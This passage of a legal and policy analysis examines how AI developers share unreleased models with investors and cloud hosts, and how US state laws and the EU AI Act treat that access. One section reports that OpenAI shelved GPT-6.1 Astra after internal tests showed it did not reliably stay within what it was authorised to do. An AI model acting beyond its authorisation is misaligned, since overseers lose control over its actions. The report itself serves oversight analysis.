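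Microsoft's rights to research IP probably survived in some form, because ending them would have been a substantial change and neither company announced one. This inference is not strong. A stock-market listing could settle the matter, because a company normally attaches its most important contracts to the public version of its registration document, although it can black out sensitive terms. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted this document for a possible listing.

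*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) almost certainly describes the April 2026 amendment, although Malik wrote on July 28 that the companies had revised their partnership "again". Every term in the article matches that amendment, including the non-exclusive licence through 2032 and the capped payments through 2030, and Malik gives no date for a new agreement. Microsoft lists only the changes of October 2025 and April 2026 in its annual report, which counts its shares as of July 23.

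### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft had used an unreleased OpenAI model well before any of these announcements. In 2021, the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before their first release, according to the safety policies Microsoft published for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

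Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the tests in India public in June 2024 through Kevin Roose's New York Times article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. He was repeating what others had told him, and a Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position and confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the trials beforehand.

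According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the records, she found approval for only one.

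Microsoft had a working version of an unreleased model and could show its output to the public before the joint review took place. Microsoft's confirmation is good evidence of this, since the company had already denied the story and gained nothing by admitting it. The episode does not show which contract term gave Microsoft the model or what limits OpenAI had placed on its use. The trials were small, and there is no evidence that they caused serious harm.

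It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still reviews models, since none of the partnership announcements from January 2025 to April 2026 mentions it. The October 2025 agreement required "appropriate safety guardrails" for post-AGI models. These might include a joint review, but OpenAI did not explain who would choose the guardrails. The October announcement mentioned no safety condition for models built before AGI.

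### Two safety frameworks for one model

Without a joint board, safeguards for a model that OpenAI trains and Microsoft runs depend on each company's own safety framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for testing frontier models that the company plans to deploy externally. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

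On an ordinary reading of the term, delivery to Microsoft is external deployment, because Microsoft's engineers do not work for OpenAI. OpenAI should then test the model and add any necessary safeguards before handing it over. But OpenAI's commitment to test applies only when it plans to deploy a model. If OpenAI regarded delivery under the licence as a private transfer between partners, a model with no planned public release could reach Microsoft without the tests OpenAI performs before a launch.

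Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework covers similar dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Microsoft tests its most capable models during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and senior executives or their delegates decide whether a model can go ahead. This schedule suits models that Microsoft trains. Microsoft can run the final test on a model licensed from OpenAI, but it can test during pre-training only if OpenAI gives it early access.

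The frameworks could complement each other if OpenAI tested the model and shared the results, and Microsoft then tested the product it built around the model. Both sets of tests are needed because Microsoft's product may give the model tools, data and permissions that OpenAI never considered. Use by Microsoft's own staff could still go unreviewed, because OpenAI might leave it to Microsoft's review, while Microsoft might not treat access for its own engineers as a deployment. A joint board could have prevented this by reviewing every transfer, but the Indian trials show that one company could begin without waiting for the board.

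### When access for Microsoft counts as deployment

Of the three state laws, only California's is now in force, and it defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party. In October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI. Microsoft is plainly a third party if that stake does not amount to control. Even if it does, which would make Microsoft an affiliate, the stronger reading of the law still treats it as a third party. OpenAI therefore has a much weaker case for calling Microsoft's use internal than Google has for use by an engineer at one of its subsidiaries.

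It is harder to determine when OpenAI makes the model available. Whether Microsoft can obtain the model without a further decision by OpenAI is a better test than whether Microsoft has a right to it. Under the second test, a model would be available from the day it is finished, even though Microsoft cannot use or copy a model that exists only on systems it cannot reach. If OpenAI automatically copied every new version into a folder that Microsoft's engineers could open, it would make the model available even if nobody opened the folder. A contractual promise to deliver the model next month would not be enough.

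The exception for developing or evaluating a model would cover a Microsoft team that looks for security flaws and reports them to OpenAI, but probably not engineers who adapt Copilot to the model or use the model to help train one of Microsoft's own.

Research IP creates a borderline case. If Microsoft's scientists study an internal OpenAI model to learn how OpenAI trained it, they are examining the model, but for Microsoft's benefit. In California, OpenAI would have to argue that this counts as evaluation. That argument will be easier in Illinois from January 2027, because the exception there also covers "researching" a model.

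If Microsoft's access counts as deployment, only OpenAI has to publish a transparency report, even if Microsoft puts the model into a product used by millions of people. Microsoft also does not have to send California a summary of the risks from its staff's use of the model.

GPT-4, the model used in the Indian trials, was almost certainly too small to count as a frontier model under California's law. If Microsoft repeated the trials with a larger unreleased model, OpenAI would have to file the report unless it could show that the access was mainly for evaluation. Microsoft would not have to file anything, even though it would have chosen the country, the users and the date.

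Microsoft would have more duties under the EU AI Act. It would be the provider of any system it built around OpenAI's model and offered in the EU under its own name, and also a deployer if its staff there used the system. OpenAI would normally remain the model's provider.

This would be true even if the handover took place in the United States. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model would reach the EU market when Microsoft put its system into service there, unless OpenAI had clearly excluded EU use. Neither company could rely on Recital 97's exception for internal processes, because Microsoft would be using OpenAI's model, not its own.

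### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. Microsoft's licence makes access to the model possible, but no published source shows that Microsoft had it.

It is also uncertain which part of the licence covers the model. OpenAI apparently meant to sell GPT-6.1 Astra when it trained the model, which would make it an ordinary model under the licence through 2032. Now that OpenAI has shelved the release, it might classify GPT-6.1 Astra as a model "intended for internal deployment or research only". The phrase could refer to either the original intention or the current one. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft had rights in either case. If the April amendment ended the rights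 to research IP, the classification could decide whether Microsoft has any right to the model.

Microsoft has a fairly good argument that OpenAI's original intention to release a model should count, because otherwise OpenAI could remove any model from the licence by postponing its release. OpenAI could reply that a model it has judged unsafe to sell should stay in the laboratory, whatever the company's earlier plans were.

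The table shows how the rules would apply if Microsoft received the model, assuming it passes the computing threshold for a frontier model.

| Microsoft's position | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| It has a licence but cannot reach the model | OpenAI has not deployed the model | No supply to Microsoft |
| It tests the model and reports faults to OpenAI | Not deployment, because the main purpose is evaluation | Probably excluded as testing before market placement |
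| Its engineers in the United States use the model to write product code | Deployment, so OpenAI owes a transparency report | The model is probably outside the Act, though the Act might cover the system if people in the EU use its output |
| Its engineers in Dublin use the model through a tool that Microsoft built | Deployment, so OpenAI owes a transparency report | OpenAI provides the model, and Microsoft is the tool's provider and deployer |
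| It sells the model's services to European businesses through Copilot | Deployment, so OpenAI owes a transparency report | OpenAI provides the model, Microsoft provides the system, and the businesses are deployers |

In the Dublin case, OpenAI could try to pass the model provider's duties to Microsoft by prohibiting use of the model in the EU. But the companies have announced no geographical limit on Microsoft's licence, so OpenAI might need Microsoft's consent to add one.

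OpenAI's legal duties could also conflict with its contract. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If OpenAI's framework did not allow it to deploy GPT-6.1 Astra in its current state, delivering the model to Microsoft for ordinary work would break state law. Refusing would breach the contract if the licence required delivery. A well-drafted licence would let OpenAI withhold a model on safety grounds, but the only safety condition the companies have announced applies to models built after AGI.

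The promise that OpenAI's products will "ship first on Azure" doesn't resolve the conflict. It concerns where OpenAI launches a product, so Microsoft could not use it to demand a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Microsoft would have to rely on its licence to OpenAI's models instead. The announced terms do not rule out Microsoft obtaining the model under that licence and offering it to its own customers after OpenAI had decided not to release it.

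## When an investor counts as part of the group

Under the state laws, an investor is a developer's affiliate only if one controls the other or the same person controls both, so a large investment and extensive access to the models are not enough. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent. Only the Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI's directors, so it controls OpenAI, even though Microsoft has a slightly larger stake and a licence to use the models.

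Control determines whether an investor's revenue counts towards the threshold for a large frontier developer. It also affects whether the investor can claim that its use of an unreleased model is internal to the group. An affiliate can at least argue this, but an investor without control is a third party on any reading, unless it helped to train the model.

### Passive stakes, influence and control

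The state laws do not define control, but their definition of "affiliate" closely follows one in US securities regulations. Those regulations define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. California's corporations code uses nearly the same words, so a court would probably start with that test. An investor with a majority of the votes almost always passes it. A minority investor can pass it too, for example if a contract lets it choose most of the board.

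British merger law has a finer scale. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK Competition and Markets Authority, distinguishes three levels of control:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals.
- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without a controlling interest.
- Legal control is a controlling interest, normally a majority of the votes.

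"Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy. A passive stake falls below all three levels. The investor shares in the profits and may have some protection for its investment, but cannot shape the company's plans.

The American test requires power to direct a company, so it most resembles the two higher levels of control in British merger law. An investor with only material influence, the lowest level, has a form of control under British law but is probably not an affiliate under the state laws.

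An investor can have access to a model without controlling its developer. A licence may let the investor run the model, and even keep a copy of the weights, without giving it any say in what the developer builds or whom it hires. A holding company is still an affiliate even if it has never used its subsidiary's models. Access can lead to control only if the contract also makes the developer dependent on the investor, for example by letting the investor veto sales to anyone else.

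### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether that influence had grown into de facto control. It considered three sources of power:

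| Source | Evidence of Microsoft's power | Evidence of OpenAI's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and governance | Microsoft was the largest investor, with over $13 billion, and its managers were in regular contact with OpenAI's | Microsoft could not appoint a director, and OpenAI had raised money from other investors and banks |
| Computing power | Microsoft had been the exclusive supplier for years, which limited what OpenAI could sell and with whom it could work | From January 2025, OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it |
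| Intellectual property and sales | Microsoft had an exclusive licence, and OpenAI's planned collaboration with a competitor of Microsoft did not go ahead | OpenAI developed its own models and made a deal with Apple |

The CMA concluded on March 5, 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The CMA therefore had no change of control to review.

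Altman's dismissal was weaker evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI than it had first appeared. OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft and told it less than an hour before the public announcement. Microsoft then had little direct contact with the board, and OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition for Altman's return. The CMA accepted that he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver".

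The CMA gave particular weight in its decision to the January 2025 changes to the computing contract. An investor's status can therefore change when the companies amend a supply agreement, even if nobody buys or sells a share. The April 2026 amendment has since made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, so a finding of control is now less likely. But the CMA also made its decision before the October 2025 reorganisation, and did not know what rights Microsoft's new shares would carry.

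### Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had even less power over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and debt that could convert into more non-voting shares, but it had no right to appoint a director. It also supplied computing power and offered Anthropic's models on its cloud platform, but neither arrangement was exclusive.

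A side letter first signed in October 2022 let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during its separate inquiry into Amazon. It accepted that consultation rights could in principle contribute to influence, but noted that other investors had the same or similar rights. On November 19, 2024, it concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

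The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), issued on September 27, also found no merger situation to investigate, but for a different reason. According to a statement quoted in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, the partnership met neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test. The authority therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, and the outcome is not a finding that it had none.

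Amazon's rights went somewhat further than Google's known rights. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* lists consultation rights and a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in Amazon's services. Anthropic also had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. That right could help Amazon buy Anthropic, but it does not let Amazon run the company before then.

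### What merger decisions can prove

None of these decisions binds a court interpreting an American AI safety law. The CMA applied a British statute to decide whether it could review a transaction for its effects on competition. It did not consider who should assess an unreleased model or whether an investor is a "third party". Its findings also cover the partnerships only as they stood on particular dates.

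A court could still find the decisions useful as evidence. The CMA had read internal documents from both Microsoft and OpenAI, including some about how the partnership worked in practice. But much of that evidence is redacted in the published version, so an attorney general would have to obtain it separately.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's statements to the CMA could also make it awkward for them to claim a shared boundary. Microsoft argued that neither its investments nor its contractual rights gave it control of OpenAI. OpenAI at first went further, denying that Microsoft had even material influence. If OpenAI later called Microsoft's use of an unreleased model internal because the companies were affiliates, it would have to explain what had changed. Companies have a reason to deny control before a competition authority and to assert it when control might spare them a public report.

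### Consultation, early access and technical information

The fullest official account of what investors receive is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission used its legal powers to demand documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report mostly describes terms as of September 2024. It omits many commercial details and often attributes a right only to "at least one" partnership, so readers usually cannot tell which investor had it.

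The report makes no finding on whether anyone broke the law or controlled anyone else. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by his colleague Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented when the commission voted to release it on January 17 (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

At least one partnership let the investor's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. An investor with these rights can learn that a new model exists before the public does, but the rights don't let it use the model, so a developer that only describes an unreleased model to an investor has not deployed it.

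Rights over the timing of a release come closer to early access. In at least one case, the developer could not launch a new model through its own interface before launching it on the investor's cloud service. The cloud company probably needs a working version before launch day to install and test it, although the FTC staff do not describe this as a right to use the model early. Access for those purposes could fall within the exception for evaluation if the company did nothing else with the model.

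Several partnerships gave investors access to models, training methods or source code, in some cases with rights to test or commercialise them. The documents also mention model specifications and processes for testing and deployment. Early in one partnership, the companies considered making the developer's models available for research. One investor called its partnership a "bridge" that would help it learn to build its own frontier models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

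Employees also carried technical knowledge between companies. Under at least one partnership, they could join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology. The state laws' exception for development covers an investor's engineer who helps finish a model at the developer's office, but not if she returns to her employer and keeps using the model for its products.

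At least one investor had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. An investor's staff are using the model if they write the prompts themselves, but a developer that sends them a file of answers has shared only output, as Google DeepMind did with the code AlphaEvolve wrote.

### Four investors compared

In February 2026 Amazon, already an investor in Anthropic, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and adding the rest if certain conditions were met. The two companies also planned customised OpenAI models for Amazon's developers to use in products for Amazon's customers. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use for training, agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in the same round.

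The table gives the publicly known terms at the dates shown. Later funding rounds may have changed the stakes.

| Investor and developer | Stake | Board rights | Disclosed access to models | Official finding on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | Roughly 27 per cent, October 2025 | No right to appoint a director, March 2025. It had an observer on the non-profit's board until July 2024 | Licence to models and products through 2032 | High material influence but no de facto control, March 2025 |
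| Google in Anthropic | Non-voting shares, with $2.55 billion invested by January 2025 | None, November 2024 | Offers released models on its cloud platform; Claude Mythos Preview for security work, April 2026 | No material influence, November 2024 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | Non-voting shares, with $8 billion invested by January 2025 | None announced | Licence to use models in Amazon's services, September 2024; Claude Mythos Preview for security work, April 2026 | No conclusion on influence, September 2024 |
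| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, February 2026 | None announced | Customised models for Amazon's products, February 2026 | None published |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion, February 2026 | None announced | None announced | None published |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, November 2025 | None announced | Claude Mythos Preview for security work, April 2026 | None published |

On these facts, none of the four is clearly an affiliate of either developer. Microsoft comes closest, and even its case is weak.

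The models OpenAI customises for Amazon could test the state laws before any dispute over affiliates does. Such a model may never go on general sale, but it can be a version of a model already on sale. Unless the adaptation amounted to a substantial modification, OpenAI would not have to publish a new transparency report, even though outsiders could not examine the version Amazon was using.

### Investors and Claude Mythos Preview

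Some of Anthropic's investors received Claude Mythos Preview. The first partners in Project Glasswing, the restricted programme Anthropic announced in April 2026, included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon and Google were already shareholders, and Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the partners would find and fix security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. The first partners also included Apple and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, so a large investment was evidently not required. The investors run some of the world's most important software and data centres, which is enough to explain their inclusion. Their existing ties with Anthropic may also have helped, but Anthropic did not give investment as a reason.

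Because the investors were repairing their own software, their access probably counted as deployment under California's law. The system card Anthropic published with the announcement can serve as the report the law requires. The case shows that a developer can share an unreleased model with its investors and still tell the public about it.

### Tesla and xAI

Control is harder to judge when two companies share a chief executive. Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, the company that combined with xAI in February 2026. He has most of the votes in SpaceX, so he controls it. At Tesla he owns roughly a fifth of the shares, and nobody owns a majority. Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI, but a stake of that size doesn't give Tesla control of xAI. The New York Legislature defines "person" to include individuals, so an individual can be the common owner who links two companies.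 Tesla is therefore xAI's affiliate only if Musk controls Tesla too.

There is a reasonable argument that Musk controls Tesla. The usual American test of control does not require a majority of votes, and he is Tesla's largest shareholder and chief executive. In January 2024, a Delaware judge found that he had controlled Tesla when its board approved his 2018 pay package, even though he had only about 22 per cent of the votes. She relied partly on his close ties to the directors and his importance to the company. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, mainly because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy.

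But that case concerned a single transaction. In 2025, Delaware changed its corporate law so that a minority shareholder counts as controlling only if it has at least a third of the votes and power over the company's management. By then, Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas. A chief executive also works for a board that can dismiss him. Jack Dorsey was chief executive of both Twitter and Square for six years, and few people would have called the two companies one group.

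Suppose SpaceX gave Tesla's engineers an unreleased version of Grok for their everyday work. If Musk does not control Tesla, this is plainly deployment. If he does, Tesla is an affiliate, but it is still a third party on the stronger reading of the state laws. To call the use internal, SpaceX would have to show both that Musk controls Tesla and that affiliates are not third parties. Tesla would probably not welcome a finding that Musk controls it, because that could help shareholders who sue over his dealings with the company.

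Tesla has the same problem as Waymo, but to a greater degree. About four-fifths of its shares belong to people other than Musk, and its directors owe duties to all of them. Sharing a chief executive may make it easy to move a model between the two companies, but their staff are still separate workforces.

### New York's list of owners

New York will require large frontier developers to name some of their owners in a disclosure statement. The owners a developer must name depend on whether its shares trade publicly. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a model or other reported information changes.

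If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of the developer, or who did at any time in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement need only name current owners of at least 50 per cent.

OpenAI's possible stock-market listing shows how much this could hide. The stakes below for Amazon and Nvidia are estimates that value OpenAI at about $840 billion after the February 2026 investment and exclude any shares the two companies already held.

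| Owner | Approximate stake in OpenAI | On the list while OpenAI is private | On the list if only the 50 per cent rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27 per cent in October 2025, less after later investment | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 per cent in October 2025, less after later investment | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 6 per cent if it invests the full $50 billion, under 2 per cent for the first $15 billion | Only if it passes 5 per cent | No |
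| Nvidia | Under 4 per cent | No | No |

Going public could therefore leave a company's list of owners empty. If OpenAI filed its first statement before going public, the state would at least have a record of the earlier owners, but if it went public first, the state might never receive one.

The more natural reading is that a listing replaces the longer list with the shorter one, but the wording leaves some doubt. The OpenAI Foundation would presumably remain the ultimate parent after a listing, and it has no shares to trade. If a non-profit body counts as a "privately or closely held company", the 5 per cent and 50 per cent rules would both apply. Google has the opposite structure, with a private subsidiary under a listed parent, and also seems to meet the conditions for both rules. New York's Department of Financial Services could settle the point through its rules.

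Federal securities law would partly make up for the loss. Anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares normally has to report it publicly, so Microsoft's stake would probably stay visible. The rule does not cover non-voting shares, so if Anthropic went public and Google's shares remained non-voting, Google might appear on neither list, although it could still disclose the stake in its own accounts.

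The state also learns little from the list about who can use a model. A pension fund that owns 6 per cent of a private developer appears on it, but a technology company that owns 4 per cent and has a licence to every unreleased model does not. But the act also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" that administers it. The office could try to use that power to ask developers which investors have access to unreleased models, whatever the size of their stakes.

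## Cloud companies that host unreleased models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic and also sell access to its Claude models through their cloud services. A cloud company that hosts a model often has a copy of the weights, and what it can do with that copy depends on the arrangement. The developer can run the model itself on rented machines, give the cloud company a copy to run, or have the cloud company forward customers' requests to the developer's own service.

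### Renting machines

A developer that rents machines opens an account with a cloud company, which assigns processors and storage to the account. The developer's engineers load their code and data, train the model and save the weights to that storage. Its staff then send requests to the model through software the developer has installed. The cloud company supplies power, repairs and network connections but plays no part in answering the requests. According to *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services, Amazon protects the infrastructure while the customer controls its own content and security settings.

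The model's weights are stored on the cloud company's hardware but in the developer's account. The developer normally decides who can use the encryption keys, although it may keep them in a service that the cloud company runs. The developer also has the logs of prompts and answers, while the cloud company can see how much computing power and network traffic the account uses. The developer can stop the model by shutting it down, and the cloud company can stop it by suspending the account or cutting the power.

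### Delivering a copy

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that offers customers models from many developers. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software for running and training it into a "Model Deployment Account". AWS keeps one such account for each developer in each AWS Region, a group of data centres in one area. AWS states that the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts and that developers have no access to them. When a customer sends a prompt, AWS runs the model and returns the answer without involving the developer.

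AWS makes this statement to reassure customers that developers cannot read their prompts. In it, AWS does not promise developers that Amazon's staff cannot access the weights. Since Amazon can run a delivered model without the developer's help, it must control the keys to that copy or have permission to use them.

Each developer previously uploaded its models to an "escrow account" that Bedrock could call, according to an earlier description that a user quoted on AWS's question forum in 2024, in answer to *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*. Developers could not see customers' prompts then either.

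One setting lets AWS staff review customers' prompts and answers, according to *Data retention*, part of AWS's European documentation. Some developers require this review before they let Amazon offer their models, but AWS does not show those developers the content. In *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, the security analysts at Securosis criticise a different setting, which gives Anthropic, for 30 days, the prompts and answers of customers who use certain models. AWS labels its setting for sharing data with developers "legacy", so this sharing may have ended, at least in Europe.

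AWS can also suspend a customer's access to any model, as it warns in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A developer that wants to withdraw a model presumably has to ask Amazon, because the developer cannot enter the account that holds the copy to delete it. Whether Amazon has to comply depends on the contract.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models in Foundry, its equivalent of Bedrock. Microsoft runs the models on Azure, separately from ChatGPT and OpenAI's own interface, and OpenAI does not see customers' prompts. Google Cloud sells Claude as a managed service on its Vertex AI platform, so customers do not run the machines themselves. Amazon's statement about closed accounts covers only Bedrock, so it does not show whether Anthropic's engineers can access the systems that run Claude at Google.

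### Forwarding requests

When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic, not Microsoft, ran the model, on Anthropic's own infrastructure and under its own data terms. Customers signed in and paid through Microsoft. The offering was a preview, and the companies may have changed the arrangement since.

A company's "own infrastructure" can include rented machines. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity from Microsoft, so Microsoft may hold Claude's weights in its data centres even if Anthropic runs the service.

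| | Rented machines | Delivered copy | Forwarded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's training on Amazon's machines | Claude on Bedrock, OpenAI's models in Foundry | Claude in Foundry at its launch |
| Who holds the weights? | The host, in the developer's account | The host, in its own account | The developer, or a host it rents from |
| Who controls the keys? | Usually the developer | In practice, the host | Usually the developer |
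| Who can run the model? | The developer | The host, for its customers | The developer, for the cloud company's customers |
| Who sees prompts and answers? | The developer | The customer, and the host if it reviews them | The customer and the developer |
| Who can switch it off? | Either company | The host, or the developer if the contract allows | Either company |

### Where developers keep unreleased models

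Cloud companies write their documentation for customers, so it describes the models they can buy. Developers disclose much less about where they keep their unreleased models. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the services that offered each kind of Claude model. Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, was available through Bedrock, Vertex AI, Azure and Anthropic itself. A separate entry covered "internal-only" models, which Anthropic used for research and for narrow tasks such as producing training data.

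An "internal-only" model is one that only the company uses, but its weights may be stored elsewhere. Anthropic has trained its models largely on machines in Amazon's and Google's data centres, so Amazon or Google probably has custody of its internal models too. That probably includes Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August and has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

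Cloud services host some models that ordinary customers cannot use. Anthropic let its partners in Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry as well as its own interface. It also offers Claude Gov, a version with fewer refusals for national security work, on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance. Anthropic said in February that it did not monitor how they used the model, so AWS was hosting a less restricted version of Claude while Anthropic could not see what users asked it.

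### When hosting becomes deployment

A developer that keeps a model on rented machines for its own staff gives the cloud company custody of the model, but arguably does not make it available "for use". The state laws' definition of deployment also includes making a model available for copying, and cloud companies do copy stored data, for example to protect it against disk failures. But they make these copies on the developer's behalf and gain no permission to run them.

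The legislatures probably did not intend storage alone on a cloud company's servers to count as deployment. Most developers train on rented machines, so if it did count, a developer would deploy almost every frontier model as soon as it saved the first weights, and the separate rules on internal use would apply to hardly anything. The answer is less certain under the federal bill's custody test, because another company physically holds the weights.

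A model copy delivered to a cloud company is much easier to classify. Amazon may run the copy for its customers, so the developer has made the model available to third parties. The developer must still publish the transparency report, because a host that has trained no models is not a frontier developer.

The deadline for the report is less clear. Suppose a developer delivers a model to Amazon two weeks before launch and publishes its report on launch day. If delivery counts as deployment, the report is two weeks late. The developer could rely on the exception for evaluation if Amazon was only installing and testing the model. It could also argue that the model was not available for use until Amazon opened it to customers, but that argument is weaker if the contract already let Amazon's own engineers use the model for their work.

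A cloud company that only forwards requests to the developer receives no copy of the model. The developer deploys the model to customers, and the cloud company acts more like a sales agent. One outside customer using the model for ordinary work is enough to end internal deployment.

A host that uses a model for its own business is also a customer. If the developer permits this, as OpenAI does in its licence to Microsoft, it has made the model available to the host. But a host that secretly runs a copy it was only supposed to store is misusing the model, and the developer has not deployed the model to it.

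The EU's rules lead to similar results. A developer that gives model weights to a host that only stores them does not place the model on the market. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a transfer of possession can be enough for supply, but the AI Act requires supply "for distribution or use", and the host does neither. Delivering a model to a cloud company that sells access to it in Frankfurt, however, is supply for distribution. The businesses that use the resulting system, not the cloud company, are then its deployers.

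### The duty to protect unreleased weights

Storing a model can matter legally even when it does not count as deployment. The state laws require a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". A host's technicians fit more naturally as external parties, because they work for another company in a building the developer does not control, but they may have permission to handle the machines, as an internal party would.

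Whether the host counts as an insider or an outsider matters less here than it does for deployment, because the developer must address both and cannot leave the host out by arguing that it is neither. But the classification could affect which measures the framework describes. Companies usually guard against insiders with background checks and limits on access, and against outsiders with defences against break-ins. For a host, the developer needs some of each, along with contract terms on who may enter the data centre and inspect the machines.

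The word "unauthorised" limits the duty. A contract that allows the host to move weights to a second data centre as a backup authorises that transfer, but it would not authorise giving the weights to the host's own AI researchers.

The duty also covers only unreleased weights, so it applies mainly to rented machines and to copies that a developer delivers before launch. The laws set no minimum level of security, but a developer must describe its security measures and follow that description. Anthropic describes its measures for California in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers the protection of model weights. California can enforce that document, whereas Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary.

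### Whether cloud staff are insiders

In November 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became the subject of a public dispute about hosts. Version 2.2, then in force, contained the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under these protections.

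Under the standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". The promise did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

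Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Habryka leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, the online forum where he published the criticism. His argument had four steps:

- The promise covered corporate espionage teams, and nothing in it exempted teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
- Claude was available in so many cloud regions that its weights had to be in many ordinary data centres.
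- A team with a senior executive's support could get physical access to the machines, for instance by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy of the model to a different machine.
- A competent team with physical access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Another participant, Max Hodak, replied that the theft would be a serious crime and that Microsoft would risk far more than it could gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's executives had committed fraud over emissions tests for a smaller gain. But his main objection was that Anthropic had promised to withstand a class of attackers, regardless of their motivation.

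His evidence about Microsoft was weaker than his evidence about Amazon. He inferred from Claude's arrival on Foundry that Anthropic was sending weights to many Microsoft data centres, but Anthropic was running that service itself.

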